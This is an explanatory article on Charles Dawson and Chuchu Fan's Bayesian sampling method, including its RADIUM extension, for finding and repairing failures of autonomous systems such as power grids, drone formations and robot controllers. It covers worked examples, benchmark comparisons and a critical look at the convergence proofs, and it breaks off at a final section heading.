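# Charles Dawson's Bayesian sampling method for predicting and repairing failures in autonomous systems

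## How the method finds and repairs failures

Engineers often use a simulator to look for weaknesses in autonomous systems, such as drone teams, aircraft collision-avoidance software or the computers that schedule a power grid, before putting them into service. Searching for inputs that make a system violate its requirements is called falsification. In 2023 Charles Dawson, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Chuchu Fan, an assistant professor of aeronautics and astronautics there, proposed a form of falsification that uses random sampling and also repairs the design. Their method draws a varied set of failures from one probability distribution and then draws improved designs from another. They presented the work, *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, at the Conference on Robot Learning that November.

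The method addresses a weakness of adversarial optimization, a common approach in which one algorithm searches for the worst disturbance and another improves the design against it. The two alternate until no small change helps either one. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help*, explain that the search may find a disturbance that is worse than similar ones but not the worst overall. When a grid operator adjusts the generators to withstand that disturbance, the grid looks secure even though a worse one exists. Starting the search from several points helps only partly, because the design can overfit to the disturbances the search finds. In a NASA seminar, *Efficiently predicting and repairing failure modes via sampling*, Fan (2023) said that checking every possible failure takes too long, while checking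 only the worst ones requires a way to find them. Even if the search found the true worst case, the engineer would have only one failure to repair, and repairing it might not fix the others.

The Texas blackout of February 2021 prompted the work in part, according to MIT News' *MIT engineers are on a failure-finding mission*. Winter storms set off failures across the state's grid and left more than 4.5 million homes and businesses without power for days. Dawson wondered whether engineers could have used the physics of the grid to find its weak points beforehand. Dawson also expects fewer mechanical breakdowns and more "failures driven by the interaction of automated decision-making and the physical world" as society relies more on automation, though the 2023 paper does not test this forecast. Dawson's doctoral thesis of May 2024, *Breaking things so you don’t have to*, includes the method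 among several tools for testing and redesigning autonomous systems. Dawson has since worked on power grids.

### The two distributions

The method needs a simulator and two lists of numbers. The list x holds the design parameters, which the engineer can change, such as generator settings, planned paths, or the weights of a neural network that controls a robot. The list y holds the disturbance (Dawson and Fan's "exogenous parameters"), meaning everything the engineer cannot control, such as wind, line outages or the movements of other vehicles. The simulator S takes both lists and computes the system's behaviour, for example each drone's position over time. A cost function J turns that behaviour into one number, which is higher for worse behaviour. Below, J(x, y) is shorthand for the cost of simulating design x with disturbance y. The method can find only failures that the simulator models.

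The engineer also assigns each disturbance and each design a prior probability before running any simulation. The prior over disturbances, p₀(y), can come from historical data or from the limits of the system's expected operating conditions. A prior over designs, p₀(x), is less intuitive because the engineer chooses the design. Dawson and Fan use it to express constraints by giving infeasible designs a low probability.

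In the power-grid example, x holds the power and voltage settings of each generator and the demand at each load, while y holds one number per transmission line. A line works normally when its number is well above zero and poorly when it is below zero. Under the prior, each line's number independently has a 5% chance of being below zero. The simulator solves the alternating-current power flow equations, and J adds the cost of generation to 100 times the total amount by which voltages, generator outputs and loads fall outside their limits.

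For a given design, the failure distribution is

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y) · e^J(x, y)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A disturbance therefore takes a large share of the samples if it is likely, if it is costly, or if it is moderately both. The logarithm of the right-hand side is J(x, y) + log p₀(y), which Dawson and Fan call the risk-adjusted cost. A conventional search would look for the single disturbance that maximizes this sum. At this point the text of *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* has "arg min", a misprint, since the search is for high cost. The power-grid paper has the correct "arg max".

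Including the prior means the user doesn't have to choose how many power lines fail at once, as other methods for the power grid require. Without a prior, a search for high cost would cut every line in the network. If we simplify by assuming that each line either works or fails, each additional outage lowers the prior by a factor of 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05). The outage must therefore add more than about 2.9 units of cost for the larger failure to be sampled more often than the smaller one.

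The repair distribution has the same form with the sign of the cost reversed. Given n failures y₁ to yₙ, it is

p(x | y₁, …, yₙ) ∝ p₀(x) · e^(−[J(x, y₁) + … + J(x, yₙ)]/n)

so that a design scores well if its average cost over those failures is low and its prior probability is high. Fan described prediction and repair to MIT News as two sides of one coin, and the formulas bear this out, because the same simulator, cost function and sampling algorithm serve for both.

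Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood, the probability of observed data given the unknown quantity. These distributions use no observed data and replace the likelihood with an exponential of a simulated cost. Dawson and Fan therefore call them "pseudo-posteriors", a term they take from *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors* (Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin, 2015). That paper defines the exponent as a measure of prediction error times a negative constant, so lower error gets more weight. The result is a true Bayesian posterior only when the exponential can serve as the likelihood of some model. If a disturbance takes 40% of the samples, that share is a guide to how much attention an engineer should give it, based on how this method combines the disturbance's probability with its severity. It is not the chance that the disturbance will happen or the share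 of failures it will cause in service.

The scale of J therefore matters. Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, note that multiplying a loss function by a constant doesn't move its minimum, but does change the balance between the loss and a prior when the two are combined. They use data to tune the constant. Dawson and Fan have no such data, and the balance depends on how the engineer writes the cost function. One unit of J offsets a fall in prior probability by a factor of e, about 2.7. In the power-grid example, the multiplier is 100, so a violation of only 0.03, in the simulator's units, is enough to offset the lower prior probability of one more line outage.

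### A worked example

The method uses continuous parameters, but the arithmetic is easier to follow in an example with three possible disturbances. Disturbance A represents ordinary conditions, B an occasional problem, and C a rare and severe one.

| Disturbance | Prior | Cost J | Prior × e^J | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 21% |
| B | 0.09 | 3 | 1.81 | 43% |
| C | 0.01 | 5 | 1.48 | 35% |

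A search that maximizes cost returns only C, while one that maximizes cost plus log prior returns only B, whose total is 0.59 compared with 0.39 for C. Sampling often returns both B and C, but it also returns A about a fifth of the time. Because A does no harm, some samples from the "failure distribution" are not failures.

Changing the units of J changes these shares a great deal, even though the disturbances and their order of severity stay the same. If every cost doubles, about 86% of the samples are C and almost none are A. If every cost halves, 63% are A and less than 9% are C.

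Suppose the engineer can choose among three designs with equal priors. Design 1, the current one, has costs of 3 on B and 5 on C. Design 2 fixes the problem on B but not the one on C, with costs of 0 and 5. Design 3 has a cost of 1 on each.

| Design | Cost on B | Cost on C | Share if only B is known | Share if B and C are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 71% | 18% |
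| 3 | 1 | 1 | 26% | 79% |

An engineer who knows only about B would most likely choose design 2, which handles B perfectly but is as bad as before on C. When both failures are on the list, 79% of the samples are design 3. Knowing only about C would also favour design 3, but only because of the particular numbers in this example. A fourth design with costs of 6 on B and 0 on C would do better than design 3 on C alone but worse on the two together.

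### RADIUM's failure threshold

In the 2023 formula a disturbance keeps gaining weight as its cost rises, without limit. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, changed this when they extended the method to robots that steer by camera. (Anjali Parashar was a doctoral student in mechanical engineering at MIT; Dawson and colleagues published the extension in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2025.) They introduce a threshold J*, the cost at which a run counts as a failure, and replace e^J by

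e^(−[J* − J]₊)

With a plain hinge, [z]₊ equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. A disturbance below the threshold receives a penalty that grows with the shortfall, and one at or above the threshold receives no penalty. If J* = 3 in the example, A has a weight of 0.90 × e^(−3), or about 0.045, while B and C keep their priors of 0.09 and 0.01. The shares become about 31%, 62% and 7%. C is more severe than B, but because both reach the threshold, C appears one-ninth as often as B, as in the prior.

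Dawson and colleagues interpret this distribution as a posterior over disturbances given that a failure has occurred. The example shows that this interpretation can be loose. Strict conditioning on failure would give A 0%, B 90% and C 10%, but here A has 31%, more than under the old formula. This is again due to the scale of J. If J and J* are both doubled, A's share drops to about 2%, and it keeps falling as the scale grows. The 2023 formula instead concentrates on C alone when the scale is large.

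RADIUM uses a smooth version of the hinge, the exponential linear unit, so that the gradient does not vanish abruptly at the threshold. In its standard form, this function levels off at −1 for large negative inputs, so severity beyond J* adds a little weight, but never more than a factor of e. In the example, C's share is about 15% instead of 7%.

The repair distribution changes in the same way. RADIUM replaces each cost J(x, yᵢ) with [J(x, yᵢ) − J*]₊, so a design gains little by improving on runs that are already acceptable. It also centres the prior over designs on the engineer's original controller. With a bell-shaped prior, the most probable repair minimizes the average excess cost plus a penalty for moving far from the original weights. Minimizing this sum is a familiar way to retrain a neural network, but RADIUM draws samples from the distribution instead of going straight to its peak.

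The engineer has to supply J*, and its value depends on the units of the cost function. Dawson and colleagues used 10 for drone formations, 4 for the smaller of two power networks and 6 for the larger.

### The loop

The distributions of designs and failures depend on each other, because the failures worth finding are those of the current design, and the best design depends on which failures the engineer has found. Dawson and Fan therefore keep a population of candidate designs and a population of candidate failures, and update them in turn.

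1. The algorithm draws both populations from their priors. At this stage the "failures" are just random disturbances.
2. It updates the designs by sampling from the repair distribution, with the current failures held fixed.
3. It updates the failures by sampling from the failure distribution, now computed for the improved designs.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then returns the design with the highest repair probability along with the latest failures.

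For the power grid and for a search game between two teams of robots, Dawson and Fan used populations of only ten designs and ten disturbances, and ran 100 rounds of ten sampling steps each.

Step 3 does not specify which of the ten designs the failures should target. In the text of the 2023 paper, they target the single best design. The pseudocode differs slightly. It scores each disturbance by the lowest cost that any design in the population achieves on it, so a disturbance scores highly only if every design does badly on it. RADIUM averages over the population, which gives a smoother distribution to sample from.

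The renewed search in step 3 is necessary because changing the design can change which conditions cause failures. Suppose the algorithm has moved from design 1 to design 3, which has a cost of 1 under both B and C but a cost of 4 under the ordinary conditions of A. An engineer who tested design 3 only on the old failures, B and C, would conclude that the repair had worked. Under the 2023 formula, more than 99% of a fresh set of samples for design 3 would be A, so the next repair would take A into account. Earlier researchers had sampled failures without repairing them. Dawson and colleagues identify the shift in the failure distribution as the design changes as one of the obstacles to adding repair, and warn that a system can still be vulnerable to other failures after every known one has been fixed.

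### Drawing the samples

Computing the shares was easy with three disturbances, but nobody can list all the possibilities and add up their weights for 80 transmission lines, or for the 1,280 numbers that describe the disturbance in the drone example. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids this sum by taking a random walk through the possibilities. It accepts or rejects each step so that, in the long run, the walk visits every region in proportion to its probability. MCMC doesn't need the total weight because it uses only the ratio of the probabilities at two points, and the total cancels in that ratio.

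Dawson and Fan mainly use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), an MCMC method. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient of the log probability at the current point and moves a short distance uphill. For failures, uphill means towards disturbances that are more likely or make the system perform worse. The algorithm then adds random noise from a bell curve to get a proposed point. Finally, it decides at random whether to move there or stay, with odds that favour more probable points. These odds also correct for the gradient making some moves more likely to be proposed than their reverse.

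A one-dimensional problem in the power-grid paper shows why the noise is useful. The function to minimize, U(x) = x⁴ − 0.5x³ − x², has a shallow minimum at −0.544 and a deeper one at 0.919, with a ridge between them at zero. Gradient descent from any negative starting point gets stuck in the shallow minimum. MALA instead samples from a probability proportional to e^(−U). At −0.544 the gradient is zero, so only noise moves the proposal. With a step size of 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.45. A draw of 0.8, which is large but not unusual, would put the proposed point at 0.256, on the far side of the ridge. That point is 0.94 times as probable as the old one, and the correction for the gradient lowers the chance of acceptance to 75%. If the algorithm accepts, the gradient at the new point pushes the sample towards the deeper minimum.

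The simulator has to supply the gradient. Dawson and Fan write theirs as differentiable simulations, programs that compute how the cost changes with each parameter by applying the chain rule backwards through the run. Without such a simulator, the method can use random-walk Metropolis-Hastings (RMH), which proposes the current point plus noise, with no uphill move. In the example above, RMH would accept the same proposal 94% of the time, since it has no gradient to correct for. MALA becomes RMH when the gradient is zero, so comparing the two is a convenient way to measure what gradients contribute. Dawson and Fan find that MALA usually needs fewer steps, and they prove a bound on the number of steps under certain conditions.

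Both algorithms can get stuck if the probable regions lie far apart, because moving between them takes many improbable steps. Tempering addresses this by multiplying the cost in the exponent by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 over the rounds. At 0 the algorithm samples from the prior, which is easy to explore, while at 1 it samples from the full distribution. At 0.5, the shares in the three-disturbance example are 63%, 28% and 9%, the same as when every cost was half as large. In 2023 Dawson and Fan included tempering as an option and reported that none of their problems needed it to converge. RADIUM makes it a standard part of the algorithm, to keep the samples from crowding into one kind of failure too early.

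The noise that lets the walk escape a shallow minimum also keeps it from settling exactly at the bottom of a deep one. Dawson and Fan therefore offer a final stage called quenching, in which the algorithm drops the noise and follows the gradient alone, for example in the last ten of 100 rounds. They report that this noticeably lowers the cost of the finished design without making the predicted failures less varied. They used 25 quenching rounds for the robot search game, ten for the power grid, and none for the aircraft controller or a robot arm that pushes objects aside.

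## Simulated tests against optimization-based methods

Dawson and Fan tested the method on five simulated problems in 2023, and a year later RADIUM added tasks in which a robot steers by camera. The main comparisons were with methods that optimize a design directly, against either random disturbances or the worst ones a search can find. The power grid test is the most important to examine because the Texas blackout helped prompt the work.

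### The power grid

The smaller network has 14 nodes, where generators, loads and lines meet, and 20 transmission lines. The larger has 57 nodes and 80 lines. The design x, which sets generation and loads, consists of 32 numbers for the smaller network and 98 for the larger. The simulator passes each line's number in y through an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, then multiplies the result by the line's normal admittance (its ability to carry current). At y = 0 a line has half its normal admittance, so the 5% "outage" chance is the chance that a line's admittance falls below half its normal value. A design fails if it violates any voltage or power limit.

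According to MIT News, conventional searches on these networks identified one power line as the most vulnerable, while sampling found that a complete blackout could occur if a second line also failed. Dawson and Fan do not discuss this pair of lines in the paper, though their project page shows a failure involving several line outages.

Under this prior, two or more lines are often out at once. With 20 independent lines, each with a 5% chance of being out, this happens in about 26% of random draws. With 80 lines, an average of four are out at once, and at least two are out in 91% of draws. Any particular pair is out together in an average of one draw in 400.

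Both networks are also small enough to check every pair of lines. The small one has 190 pairs and the large one 3,160. At the simulation times Dawson and colleagues report for RADIUM, about 0.001 and 0.011 seconds per run, testing every pair against one design would take less than a second on the small network and about 34 seconds on the large one. Even testing every combination of working and failed lines on the small network, just over a million, would take only about 21 minutes, though the large network's 80 lines have far too many combinations to test. These checks ignore partial outages, and an engineer would have to repeat them whenever the design changed. Still, the two-line blackout is evidence that sampling can beat a local search, but it doesn't show that the failure was hard to find by other means.

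Adversarial search can also find outages that involve several lines. In *Adversarially Robust Learning for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, Donti, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) let the search spread a fixed budget of outages over all lines and generators. On a 14-node network with a budget of two, it took five steps to find a damaging combination of partial outages on several lines. They also scheduled a 4,622-node network to withstand any three simultaneous outages, which took 21 minutes on a laptop even though there are more than 38 billion such combinations. On a random sample of 428,730 triple outages, their schedule led to 1,122 violations, compared with 4,086 for a schedule that ignored outages and 5,391 for one that guarded only against single outages. Dawson and Fan cite this work as a model for their own adversarial baseline, so the single-line result probably reflects where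 that baseline's search got stuck.

### The grid prior and the Texas blackout

The prior treats line failures as independent, so the chance that ten or more of the 20 lines fail together is only about one in 90 million. A single ice storm could plausibly cause that many failures. Donti and colleagues mention correlated outages from extreme weather as a reason to plan for several failures at once. Dawson and Fan's method accepts any prior with a known, differentiable density, including one without independence, so an engineer could add a variable for weather severity that raises every line's chance of failing. Dawson and Fan did not do this for the grid, and they list the need to know the prior as a notable limitation.

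The Texas outages also show that power lines may be the wrong components to vary. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) is the official inquiry by FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. It counted 4,124 outages, reductions in output and failures to start at 1,045 generating units in Texas and neighbouring regions. Freezing caused 44.2% of these and fuel problems 31.4%, mostly shortages of natural gas. Mechanical and electrical faults, which also became more common as temperatures fell, caused another 21%. For more than two days the Texas grid operator lacked an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half the state's record winter demand. It ordered blackouts that reached 20,000 megawatts to keep the grid from collapsing.

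Power lines played a smaller, indirect part. FERC's preliminary findings, *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), report that weather-related line outages and the ordered blackouts cut power to gas wells and processing plants, which left power stations with less fuel. The emergencies they describe over strained transmission lines were in the neighbouring MISO and SPP grids.

Dawson and Fan's benchmark could not have reproduced the generator failures in the Texas storm. It includes generator output in x, the part the engineer chooses, so no generator ever freezes or runs out of gas. A more faithful model would put each generator's availability in y, along with the cold that can make generators fail together. Choosing the prior would still be difficult. Dawson and Fan suggest that a line's failure rate could come from its manufacturer, but in the Texas storm 81% of the freezing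 failures happened at temperatures above the unit's stated design limit. A prior based on those limits would have greatly underestimated the probability of most of these failures.

### Four other problems

The other 2023 problems range from five uncertain numbers to 1,280.

| Problem | Design x | Disturbance y | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot search | Paths of 6 or 12 seekers (60 or 120 numbers) | Paths of 10 or 20 hiders (100 or 200) | A hider escapes detection |
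| Drone formation | Paths of 5 or 10 drones (30 or 100) | Wind and the strength of the links between drones (1,280) | The communication network nearly splits |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Neural network controller and the altitude at which it activates (about 1,800) | Starting altitude, roll, pitch, roll rate and pitch rate (5) | The aircraft hits the ground |
| Bottle pushing | Neural network that plans the push (about 1,200) | Size, mass, balance and friction of the object, and its measured size (7) | The object tips over or does not move |

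In the search problem, a seeker detects a hider by coming within a fixed range. The cost takes each hider's closest distance to any seeker, subtracts the range, and adds up the results. This doesn't quite match the failure criterion. With a range of 0.25 metres, nine hiders that seekers run into contribute −2.25 in total, and a tenth that stays a metre out of range adds only 1. The cost is then −1.25, which is low even though the search has failed.

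For the drones, Dawson and Fan measure connectivity with the second eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix, which drops to zero when the network splits in two. The disturbance, y, has so many dimensions because it includes the weights of a small neural network that generates the wind. The F-16 typically starts at about 1,500 feet with its nose 36 degrees below the horizon, and the existing controller can't save it from every such start. Dawson and Fan kept the pushing simulator crude, treating the object as a cylinder on a flat surface, to see whether the resulting repairs would carry over to a real arm.

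### The 2023 comparison

Dawson and Fan compared their method with two others, using the same population sizes and total number of simulations for each. Domain randomization minimizes a design's average cost over randomly drawn disturbances. Adversarial gradient descent, as applied here, uses gradient steps to optimize whole populations of designs and disturbances against each other.

The adversarial baseline is modeled partly on Dawson and Fan's own earlier work. Their 2022 paper, *Robust Counterexample-guided Optimization for Planning from Differentiable Temporal Logic*, planned satellite rendezvous missions. The method started with a few random disturbances and optimized the plan against their average. It then used a local search to find the disturbance that hurt the new plan most, added it to the list, and repeated the process. Each new plan still had to handle the earlier disturbances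 because none were removed. The 2023 baseline, as they describe it, moves a population of fixed size, so a failure it has already repaired can drop out. The 2022 method might therefore have been a stronger baseline.

Each method returned a design and a set of predicted failures. Dawson and Fan then tested each design on 100,000 disturbances drawn at random from the prior. If the predicted failures are mild but some of the random cases are severe, an engineer who relied on the predictions would be overconfident.

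On the formation and grid problems, both optimization-based methods led to this mistake. Every failure they had predicted appeared to be repaired, yet the random tests had a long tail of high costs. On the search problem, adversarial gradient descent found useful failures, but domain randomization did not. Only the sampling method, with or without gradients, accurately predicted its own design's worst performance on these problems.

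The result for domain randomization is unsurprising if it has only a few disturbances to sample. Ten random draws will miss a failure that occurs 1% of the time in about nine attempts out of ten. Dawson and Fan warned in 2022 that the approach may need many samples. The poor result for adversarial gradient descent is more informative, because that method deliberately searches for failures and had the same information about costs, gradients and priors as Dawson's method.

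The results for the designs were less one-sided. On the formation problem, sampling found much better designs than either of the other methods. On the search problem, its designs were only slightly better than those from adversarial gradient descent and no better than those from domain randomization. On the grid problem, its designs were much less likely to lead to very high costs but were more expensive in the best case, because securing the network against outages costs money even when every line works.

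Domain randomization also sometimes achieved a lower average cost. Dawson and Fan attribute this to its easier set of disturbances, and suggest repairing designs against a mixture of predicted failures and ordinary random cases. Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over random draws, so an operator who cares mainly about typical performance could reasonably prefer it. For rare, severe outages, the tail of the cost distribution matters more, and the grid and formation results favour sampling in the tail.

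All 100,000 test cases come from the same prior that the method used to find failures, so they test the search well but not whether the prior is realistic. For example, a grid design that passes has withstood independent line outages but could still fail in a storm, when line outages are often correlated.

### RADIUM's benchmarks

Dawson and colleagues widened the comparison to 12 environments. Six are the small and large versions of the search, formation and grid problems. The other six put a camera in the loop:

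- A car overtakes two others on a highway, or crosses an intersection with no signals. The other vehicles' actions are uncertain, with 20 and 30 dimensions respectively.
- A drone flies through a cluttered space in wind, in two versions with 12 dimensions each.
- A robot grasps a box or a mug while another object sits nearby. The uncertain positions take four dimensions.

The controllers are neural networks with between 64,000 and 266,000 parameters, far larger than any design in the 2023 tests.

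Dawson and colleagues also tested a competing method, Learning to Collide, which does not need gradients from the simulator. It uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that tries random scenarios and makes those with high costs more likely in later rounds. On the camera tasks, they used the starting controller in place of domain randomization because they had already trained it on random conditions. They ran each method with four random seeds and measured the repaired controller's failure rate on 1,000 random cases.

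On the six problems without cameras, RADIUM had lower failure rates and costs than its rivals when both used gradients, and also when neither did. But both ordinary gradient methods generally beat the gradient-free version of RADIUM, so having gradients mattered more than sampling on these problems. These results look less favourable to gradient-free sampling than those from 2023, perhaps partly because the set-up differed. Dawson and Fan wrote in 2023 that their gradient-free version ended with quenching, which follows the gradient, whereas in the 2024 tests only the gradient-based version had that stage.

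In the tests that involved cameras, adversarial gradient descent no longer had lower failure rates than Learning to Collide, while both versions of RADIUM did well. Dawson and colleagues suggest that poor gradients from the image renderer may be the cause. When one object passes in front of another, a pixel switches abruptly from one object's colour to the other's. The slope of the pixel's colour is zero on either side of this jump and infinite at it, so a gradient computed through the image can miss the effect of the movement or greatly exaggerate it.

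Ordinary gradient descent always follows the gradient, so one greatly exaggerated gradient can move a partly repaired controller far from a good solution. MALA can reject such a step. If the step would raise the controller's average excess cost by 5 units, the ratio of probabilities gives it less than a 1% chance of acceptance, before the correction for the gradient. When MALA rejects a step, it keeps the current controller and wastes only a simulation.

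This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate it. Dawson and colleagues do not report testing gradient descent with a similar check, such as refusing any step that increases the cost function. That test would show how much of RADIUM's advantage comes from rejecting bad steps and how much from exploring at random. They also used the same settings for all the methods, apart from quenching, which simplifies the comparison, but a step size that suits a sampler may not suit gradient descent.

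### Diversity, rare failures and missing rivals

Dawson and Fan claim that their method predicts "a more diverse, representative set of failure modes" than optimization does. Their evidence supports "representative" better than "diverse." In 2023 they compared costs, as described above, but did not count distinct kinds of failure or measure how far apart the predicted disturbances were. Ten nearly identical line outages could have the same range of costs as ten unrelated ones. The performance of the repaired designs offers some indirect support for diversity, because a design repaired against only one kind of failure would probably have had a worse tail on the random tests.

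The size of the 2024 tests limits what they can show about safety. Dawson and colleagues give exact figures for one highway-driving controller, which they later put on a model car. Its failures in 1,000 simulated cases fell from 44 (4.4%) to 6 (0.6%). That is a clear improvement, but with only six failures the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 1.3%. Even a controller with no failures in 1,000 cases could have a true rate of up to 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. A crash that happens once in 100,000 runs would almost certainly not appear. The 2023 test sets were 100 times larger, so they are better suited to finding such cases.

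Both studies omit S-TaLiRo and adaptive stress testing, two established falsification tools that Dawson and colleagues cite. S-TaLiRo takes a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when, and computes the margin by which a simulated run meets it. It then uses randomized optimization, such as simulated annealing, to search for a run with a negative margin, which violates the requirement. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning or tree search to choose disturbances one time step at a time, looking for the most likely sequence that ends in failure.

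Learning to Collide partly represents this family because it also searches without gradients. But both tools can escape the kind of local optimum where adversarial gradient descent got stuck, so beating that baseline is weak evidence that sampling would outperform them. They look for failures without repairing the design, so a direct comparison could only test prediction, by counting how many distinct failures each method finds with the same number of simulations.

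## Proofs, speed and other ways of sampling failures

An MCMC run can end before the random walk reaches a serious failure that lies far from its starting point. Dawson and Fan address this problem with a theorem on the number of steps their gradient-based sampler, MALA, needs and with measurements of its speed.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The cost J is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance.
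- Outside a ball of radius R, the log prior is m-strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards by at least m in every direction. (The paper has "convex", a slip of sign.)
- m is greater than L.

With a suitable step size, MALA then needs at most on the order of

d² ln(1/ε)

steps per round, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of design parameters or disturbance parameters, whichever is larger. The tolerance ε limits how far the sampler's probability for any set of outcomes can differ from the correct one. Doubling d roughly quadruples the number of steps. By contrast, an exhaustive search over ten values per parameter would take ten times as long with each parameter added.

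The theorem builds on *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which proved a bound of this kind for smooth distributions whose logarithm is strongly concave outside a ball. Dawson and Fan show that the prior can provide this strong concavity. The cost can curve upwards by at most L and the log prior curves downwards by at least m, so their sum curves downwards by at least m − L far from the centre.

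The expression d² ln(1/ε) leaves out a constant factor of e^(40LR²), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ when LR² = 1. Even this is too low, because in the theorem of Ma and colleagues L describes the whole log target, including the prior. The prior's curvature is at least m, which exceeds L, so the smoothness constant that the proof can guarantee is more than 2L. With LR² = 1, the factor is then above e⁸⁰, or about 5 × 10³⁴. MALA may be far faster in practice than this upper limit, but a limit this large gives an engineer no useful assurance.

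The exponential factor disappears if R is zero, as it is for a Gaussian (bell-curve) prior, whose logarithm curves downwards everywhere. But then the third assumption causes trouble. In one dimension, the curvature of the log failure distribution is

(log p₀)″ + J″ ≤ −m + L < 0

at every point, and a function that curves downwards everywhere has only one peak. The same argument works along any line in higher dimensions. With a Gaussian prior, the theorem therefore excludes the separate failure modes that the method is supposed to find. The power-grid example has a Gaussian prior on the state of each line, so it falls under this restriction.

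A prior that is flat over some region allows several peaks there, but the ball must contain the whole region. In the smaller robot search problem, 50 control points set the paths of the ten hiders, and each point can lie anywhere in an arena of 3.2 by 2 metres. R² is then at least 178, and even if L is only 0.01, the factor e^(40LR²) is about 10³¹. Keeping the Gaussian prior and requiring the cost to curve gently only far from the centre would also allow separate peaks, but R would no longer be zero and the exponential factor would return.

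The experiments do not satisfy the assumptions either. The grid's penalty is a hinge whose slope jumps from 0 to 100 when a voltage crosses its limit, so no finite L exists. Dawson and Fan acknowledge that smoothness is hard to verify and fails when rigid objects touch. They also ran only five or ten steps per round in 2023, while d² is about 1.6 million for the drone formation. Each round continues from the last, but the drone runs still totaled only 250 steps and the grid runs 1,000.

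The step sizes give a rough idea of how far the walk could explore. For the grid designs, the noise in one step has a standard deviation of about 0.0014, so over the 900 steps before quenching, noise alone would typically move each design parameter by about 0.04. It would typically move each line state by about 4. The sampler could therefore explore outages widely, but any variety among the grid designs must have come mostly from their ten random starting points.

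Even a perfect sampler can miss a failure mode when it returns so few samples. Ten independent draws would miss a mode with a 10% share of the distribution about 35% of the time. The theorem also allows the sampler to omit any mode whose share is below ε.

The theorem doesn't support Dawson and Fan's inference that their method predicts failures more accurately than gradient-free methods given the same number of samples, because it sets no lower bound on the steps a gradient-free sampler needs. Ma and colleagues do prove a lower bound, but for optimizers. They construct a function with exponentially many small pockets, only one of which contains the minimum. Any algorithm that learns about the function only from its values and derivatives at chosen points needs a number of steps exponential in d to find that pocket.

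Their bound for using the Langevin sampler to find that minimum is also exponential in d. Sampling is easier because a tiny pocket usually holds little probability, so a sampler can come close to the correct distribution without entering the pocket. This is a drawback for safety testing, since a severe failure that occurs only under a narrow range of conditions can lie in such a pocket.

### Which designs the loop favours

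The convergence theorem covers the sampling within one round. RADIUM's second theorem is about the result of alternating between repair and prediction for many rounds. Dawson and colleagues simplify the algorithm to one design and one disturbance and use the plain hinge. In the long run, according to the theorem, the loop visits design x with a probability proportional to

p₀(x) · E[min(1, e^(J(x, y) − J*))] / E[e^(J(x, y) − J*)]

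where E is the average over disturbances drawn from the prior. (This form comes from an intermediate line of the proof. The final formula in the paper omits a factor, the probability that the cost stays below the threshold.) If a design never fails, the two averages are equal and the design keeps its prior weight. Severe failures make the denominator very large, while the numerator cannot exceed 1. The loop should therefore favour designs that rarely fail, and particularly those that rarely fail badly.

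The proof treats the loop as a Gibbs sampler, a standard MCMC method that updates one group of variables at a time. This requires the repair and failure distributions to be the two conditional distributions of a single joint distribution. Dividing one by the other leaves a factor of e^(J(x, y) − J*), and a joint distribution exists only if this factor splits into a function of x times a function of y. The cost must therefore be the sum of a term that depends only on the design and a term that depends only on the disturbance. The best design is then the same for every disturbance, which removes most of the difficulty of repair.

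A small example shows how far off the formula can be for other costs. Suppose two disturbances are equally likely, the threshold J* is 2, and two designs have equal priors. Design 1 has a cost of 0 under one disturbance and 4 under the other, while design 2 has a cost of 1 under both. The formula gives design 1, which fails half the time, a share of 13%. An exact calculation of the alternating steps gives it 27%. The loop still gives the safer design the larger share, but by a much smaller margin than the theorem predicts.

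### What gradients cost in time

On several of the 2023 problems, MALA needed about half as many iterations as RMH, its gradient-free counterpart. The advantage was larger in problems with more dimensions. Computing the gradient typically made each iteration two to three times slower. Dawson and Fan say the faster convergence makes up for this, but with half as many iterations, MALA would take the same total time as RMH if each iteration took twice as long, and 50% more if each took three times as long.

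The timings that Dawson and colleagues published for RADIUM show that the extra cost varies greatly from task to task.

| Task | Seconds per run without gradient | With gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid, 14 nodes | 0.0012 | 0.0017 | 1.4 |
| Power grid, 57 nodes | 0.011 | 0.014 | 1.3 |
| Formation, 5 drones | 0.033 | 0.054 | 1.7 |
| Formation, 10 drones | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.1 |
| Robot search, small and large | 0.0015 and 0.0046 | 0.0036 and 0.011 | 2.4 and 2.3 |
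| Highway driving | 0.70 | 1.72 | 2.5 |
| Intersection | 2.22 | 6.65 | 3.0 |
| Drone with camera | 0.39 | 1.77 to 1.83 | 4.5 to 4.7 |
| Grasping | 0.0045 | 0.0049 | 1.1 |

If MALA needs half as many runs as RMH, it saves time wherever the ratio is below 2. On the grid, it would finish in about two-thirds of RMH's time. On the camera-guided drone, it would take more than twice as long as RMH, and it would save time only if it needed less than a quarter as many runs. The shortest timings vary a lot between runs, so their ratios are approximate.

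Dawson and Fan measured convergence by testing the best design after each round on the same 100 random disturbances. This shows how quickly the designs improve, but gives little evidence of whether the predicted failures include every mode. A failure with a probability of one in 1,000 would be absent from the test set about 90% of the time. Their finding that tempering was unnecessary is uncertain for the same reason. The important modes may have been close enough together for the walk to reach them all, or the walk may have missed one without the measurements revealing it.

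### Earlier samplers and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

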